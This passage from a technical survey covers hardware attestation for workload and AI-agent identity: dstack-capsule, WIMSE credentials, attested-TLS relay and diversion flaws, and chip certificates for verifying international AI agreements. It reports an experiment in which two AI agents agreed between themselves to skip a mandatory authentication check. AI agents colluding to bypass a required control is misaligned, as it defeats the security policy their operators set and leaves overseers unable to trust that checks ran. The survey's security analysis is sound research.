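An outside verifier checks Intel's signature, compares the operating system's measurements with an approved list, and replays the log of the agent's startup. It then hashes the specification it expects and compares the result with the hash of the pod's specification. This hash identifies an image exactly only if the specification names the image by the image's hash. If the specification uses a label such as "latest", the publisher can change the software without changing the specification or its hash.

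Intel's processor signs the pod's hash without verifying it, so the hash's accuracy depends on the agent. SPIRE's agent uses the kernel to identify its callers in much the same way. In dstack-capsule, however, the hardware has measured the kernel and the agent's configuration, and an intruder on the host cannot alter either.

If the three services on the captured server in the example cluster ran as pods in one such virtual machine, root on the host would give the intruder none of the seven identities. An intruder who escaped from a container and got root inside the virtual machine would be in the position Garzi tested, and could presumably obtain the identities of all three services. That intruder might even obtain all seven identities by putting the hash of a pod that never ran there into a quote, unless verifiers also check which workloads each node may run.

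### What Yang and colleagues tested

Yang and colleagues started three pods with different images and settings, and Intel's verification software accepted all the quotes, each of which contained the right pod's details. When they forged a pod's identifier in a request, the agent ignored the forgery and returned the caller's real identity. After the fuse, the node refused a pod that requested access to the host's network. Starting 20 more pods did not change the platform register.

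| | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a small pod | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Memory for the platform | 793 MB per node | None shared between pods |
| Extra memory per idle pod | About 2 MB | About 2,075 MB |
| Idle pods on 64 GB | 86, the most Kubernetes allowed | About 30 |

A pod gets its quote in about 24 milliseconds, fast enough to attest each time it requests a key. The startup times are averages of only five runs. Yang and colleagues list Intel's Ice Lake processors for the tests, although Intel introduced TDX in a later generation of server chips. The listing may be a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which hardware produced the timings.

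The memory saved by sharing a virtual machine matters less for AI services than for small programs. Three pods on an inference server would need about 6.2 GB in separate virtual machines and 0.8 GB in a shared one, but a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A bigger problem for AI services is that dstack-capsule does not yet include GPUs in its evidence, so a verifier cannot tell from a pod's quote whether its GPU is in confidential mode.

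Yang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could escape from a container. They rely on several layers of defence against escapes, including a setting that turns root inside a container into an ordinary user outside it, and separate encryption of each pod's disk. They plan a formal model of the protocol but have not built one. Their threat model covers a cloud operator who conspires with a pod's developer, but excludes side channels and flaws in the processor's microcode. The design does not protect against a leaked Intel key like those in TEE.fail.

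### Evidence behind a credential

The IETF's WIMSE working group is writing standards for the credentials that workloads show to one another. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, 2026) defines a Workload Identity Token, a JSON Web Token that ties a workload's name to a public key. Other drafts specify how the sender proves that it holds the matching private key, for example through mutual TLS or signed web requests.

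As with SPIRE's certificates, any attestation for these tokens happens before the issuer signs them. The service that receives a token usually has to trust that the issuer checked the hardware.

The draft *TWI Reference Architecture* (2025) identifies shortcomings in the WIMSE architecture for trustworthy workload identity (TWI). It defines the link between a credential and the record of where the workload came from as "strong" if it leads back to a root of trust, typically through attestation. "Strong" here means auditable, and a thief may still be able to copy the credential's private key from memory.

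The IETF's page for *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts in June 2026. Developers can build on them, but the details may still change.

### Evidence inside a connection

Attested TLS includes attestation evidence in the connection, so the receiving program can check it directly. An ordinary TLS 1.3 connection begins with a handshake, in which the server creates a temporary key pair, from which both sides compute their encryption keys, and signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. The IETF draft *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts designs by whether attestation takes place before, during or after the handshake. Evidence from before the handshake is not fresh for each session, as Sardar (2025) notes, and does not cover the program's integrity while it runs.

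Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a more serious problem in designs that send evidence in place of the usual certificate, including Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft. Suppose a client wants to reach an inference service in a guarded data centre. An attacker who controls the network redirects the connection to another genuine server, which runs the same approved software in a building where the attacker can open the machines. That server's evidence is valid and matches its own temporary key, so the client accepts it. Ordinary TLS would catch the switch, because the second server does not hold the private key for the first one's certificate.

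In *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) analysed the IETF draft with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. They concluded that the draft broke server authentication and proposed sending the evidence after a normal handshake instead. The finding may also matter for dstack-capsule, whose agent uses an RA-TLS connection to get keys from its key service. Whether diversion works there depends on what else the agent and the key service check.

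In a relay attack, the attacker opens a session with the genuine server, takes the evidence tied to it and reuses it in a separate session with the client. According to *TEE Anchor*, this works against designs that tie the evidence only to a nonce, for the same reason as the cuckoo attack. If the evidence also covers the server's certificate, the attacker needs the matching private key or a leaked attestation key. This conclusion is more optimistic than Sardar's finding that none of seven bindings prevented relays. The two may differ mainly in whether they assume an attacker can obtain such a key.

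Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw (CVE-2026-33697) lies in the binding, not in the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, and recommends its approach of attesting a server before giving it a credential. This avoids the fragile step of combining evidence with a handshake, but the client again has to trust the credential's issuer.

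*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that keeps the attestation evidence in the connection without changing TLS. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary key originated inside the protected virtual machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. An attacker outside the machine could relay the encrypted messages but could not compute the keys to read them. Applications, certificates and TLS libraries need no changes, which removes a large obstacle to adoption.

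The IETF has since set up a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to standardise attested connections. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating it, describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. That is a sensible response to the earlier flaws, but the group has not settled on a design:

- Sheffer (2026), in *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, proposes an extension that lets either side, or both, attest with any technology.
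- The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) compares ways to bind evidence during the handshake, some of which fall outside the group's charter.
- Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, offer a common vocabulary, but as of July 2026 theirs was an individual submission that the group had not adopted.

### Hardware beneath an AI agent's identity

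AI agents make the gap harder to close because they choose their steps as they run, so the same software can act differently each time. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that for a program with a fixed execution path, attesting the code amounts to attesting its behaviour, but evidence about an agent's server does not show what the agent will do there. They call the problem of establishing this behavioural attestation and consider it unsolved.

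They suggest a partial remedy, which they label speculative. If an agent's tools stay the same throughout a session, the operator could include them in the initial measurement. A service dealing with the agent could then confirm that the agent had only those tools. But a signature on a harmful tool would make the evidence misleading, so the evidence's reliability depends on how carefully someone reviewed each tool. An agent might also combine approved tools to do something nobody approved, such as copying out private data. Thiergart and colleagues describe the same difficulty with approved operations on accelerators.

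Kurtz and Krawiecka cite the most useful experiment in this part of the taxonomy, by Rodriguez Garzon and others. A policy required two agents to authenticate each other, but in one run they agreed to skip the check in one direction. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary code outside the language model has to enforce authentication. They did not test their own attestation proposals. They place hardware attestation in the last two of four adoption phases, after an organisation has listed its agents, assigned them owners and deployed SPIFFE.

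*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) sketches a more specific system for regulated uses such as recommending drug doses. SPIRE gives each agent a short-lived certificate, which the agent exchanges for a token that permits one class of action. The system ties the token to the measurement of the agent's protected environment so that malware on the host can't reuse it. A separate component limits which words the model can produce, so that a dose above the permitted maximum has zero probability. Attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, so the system repeats it only once per period (60 seconds in the medical example). A new safety rule may therefore take almost a minute to come into effect.

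Sharma checked part of this design with TLA+, a language for describing a system so that software can explore its possible states. The check covered one agent, three possible actions and a handful of policy versions. It reached 324 distinct states and found none in which the system permitted a forbidden action. None of the model's five variables represents a certificate, a token or a measurement, so the result supports the policy logic but not the tie between identity and hardware.

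Sharma has not tested the target of less than one millisecond per check on real hardware. The description also leaves a conflict between speed and security unresolved. Sharma places the filter on the model's words in the processor's encrypted memory in one passage, and on the GPU, which the design treats as untrusted, in another. If the filter runs on the GPU, an intruder who controls the GPU may be able to skip it.

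Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built and tested an identity system for agents that uses signatures without any hardware evidence. It rejected all 600 attacks in his tests and added 0.22 milliseconds to a request over a network. Prakash acknowledges that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees to fixed workloads through hardware attestation, but this is true only if the operator has chosen a hardware-based method, such as a TPM key.

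### A certificate that has to convince a rival state

Under an agreement between states to limit AI, the owner of the hardware may want to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, discusses how a state could prove what it does with thousands of AI chips. One of its six approaches is a hardware-backed workload certificate, in which the chips sign a statement that particular code and data produced a model, or that a particular model produced certain outputs.

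A workload identity names a program, whereas this certificate records what a program did. Baker and colleagues outline the procedure as follows:

1. The state under inspection loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference. It also declares where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. System software, which secure boot keeps in place, compares these declarations with the code and with how data moves while the job runs. It can't rely on the job's final output, because a cheater could disguise forbidden weights as harmless data.
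3. The same software, or a program in a confidential environment, tests whether the model meets the agreed rules.
4. The chips sign the result, and the other state checks the signature.

The inspected state could delete an incriminating certificate, so the procedure also has to show that the set is complete. Chips could count their certificates on a counter that nobody can reset, or slow down unless the inspecting state confirms receipt. The two sides could also compare the chips' total running time with the time the certificates cover. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, they total 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 6.5 million, the inspected state would have to explain the other 700,000, which equal about 970 chips running for the whole month.

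The chain of trust in ordinary attestation ends at a manufacturer's root certificate. A government may not trust a manufacturer in a rival state, because the manufacturer could have built in a back door. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scanning them under a microscope and comparing the result with the published design. The inspecting state would also need to examine the design and revoke the designer's ability to sign firmware updates. The two states could create the reference values together by emulating an approved boot in a confidential environment.

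Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips is secure enough for this. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and they estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The inspected state also has physical control of its servers, which it could use for attacks such as TEE.fail. The plan therefore depends on chips that reveal tampering and on random inspections to look for it.

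Some parts of the procedure already exist. A limited form of the certificate is available as open-source software, and the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. The full procedure is an outline based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could start with other methods, such as whistleblower programmes, while engineers work on the chips.

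### Trust and maturity compared

| Proposal | What its users have to trust | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| dstack-capsule | Intel, the system image, the agent and the key service | Open-source code that its developers tested, without GPU evidence |
| WIMSE credentials | The issuer and the checks it made | Working-group drafts |
| Attested TLS | The processor's maker and the exact binding of evidence to the connection | Competing drafts, after formal analyses found attacks on earlier designs |
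| Tool attestation for agents | The processor's maker and whoever reviews the tools | A speculative proposal |
| Ethical Hyper-Velocity | The processor's maker and the written rules for permitted actions | A check of the policy logic in a small model |
| Workload certificates between states | Chips that the inspecting state has examined itself | An outline, with a limited version of one part |

In the example cluster, dstack-capsule would save memory but could not yet attest the GPUs that the inference services need. An operator who wants GPU evidence now would need a separate confidential virtual machine for each service, with a short-lived certificate issued after attestation. The storage service could accept that certificate through ordinary mutual TLS, so the operator would not have to wait for the SEAT group to choose a design.
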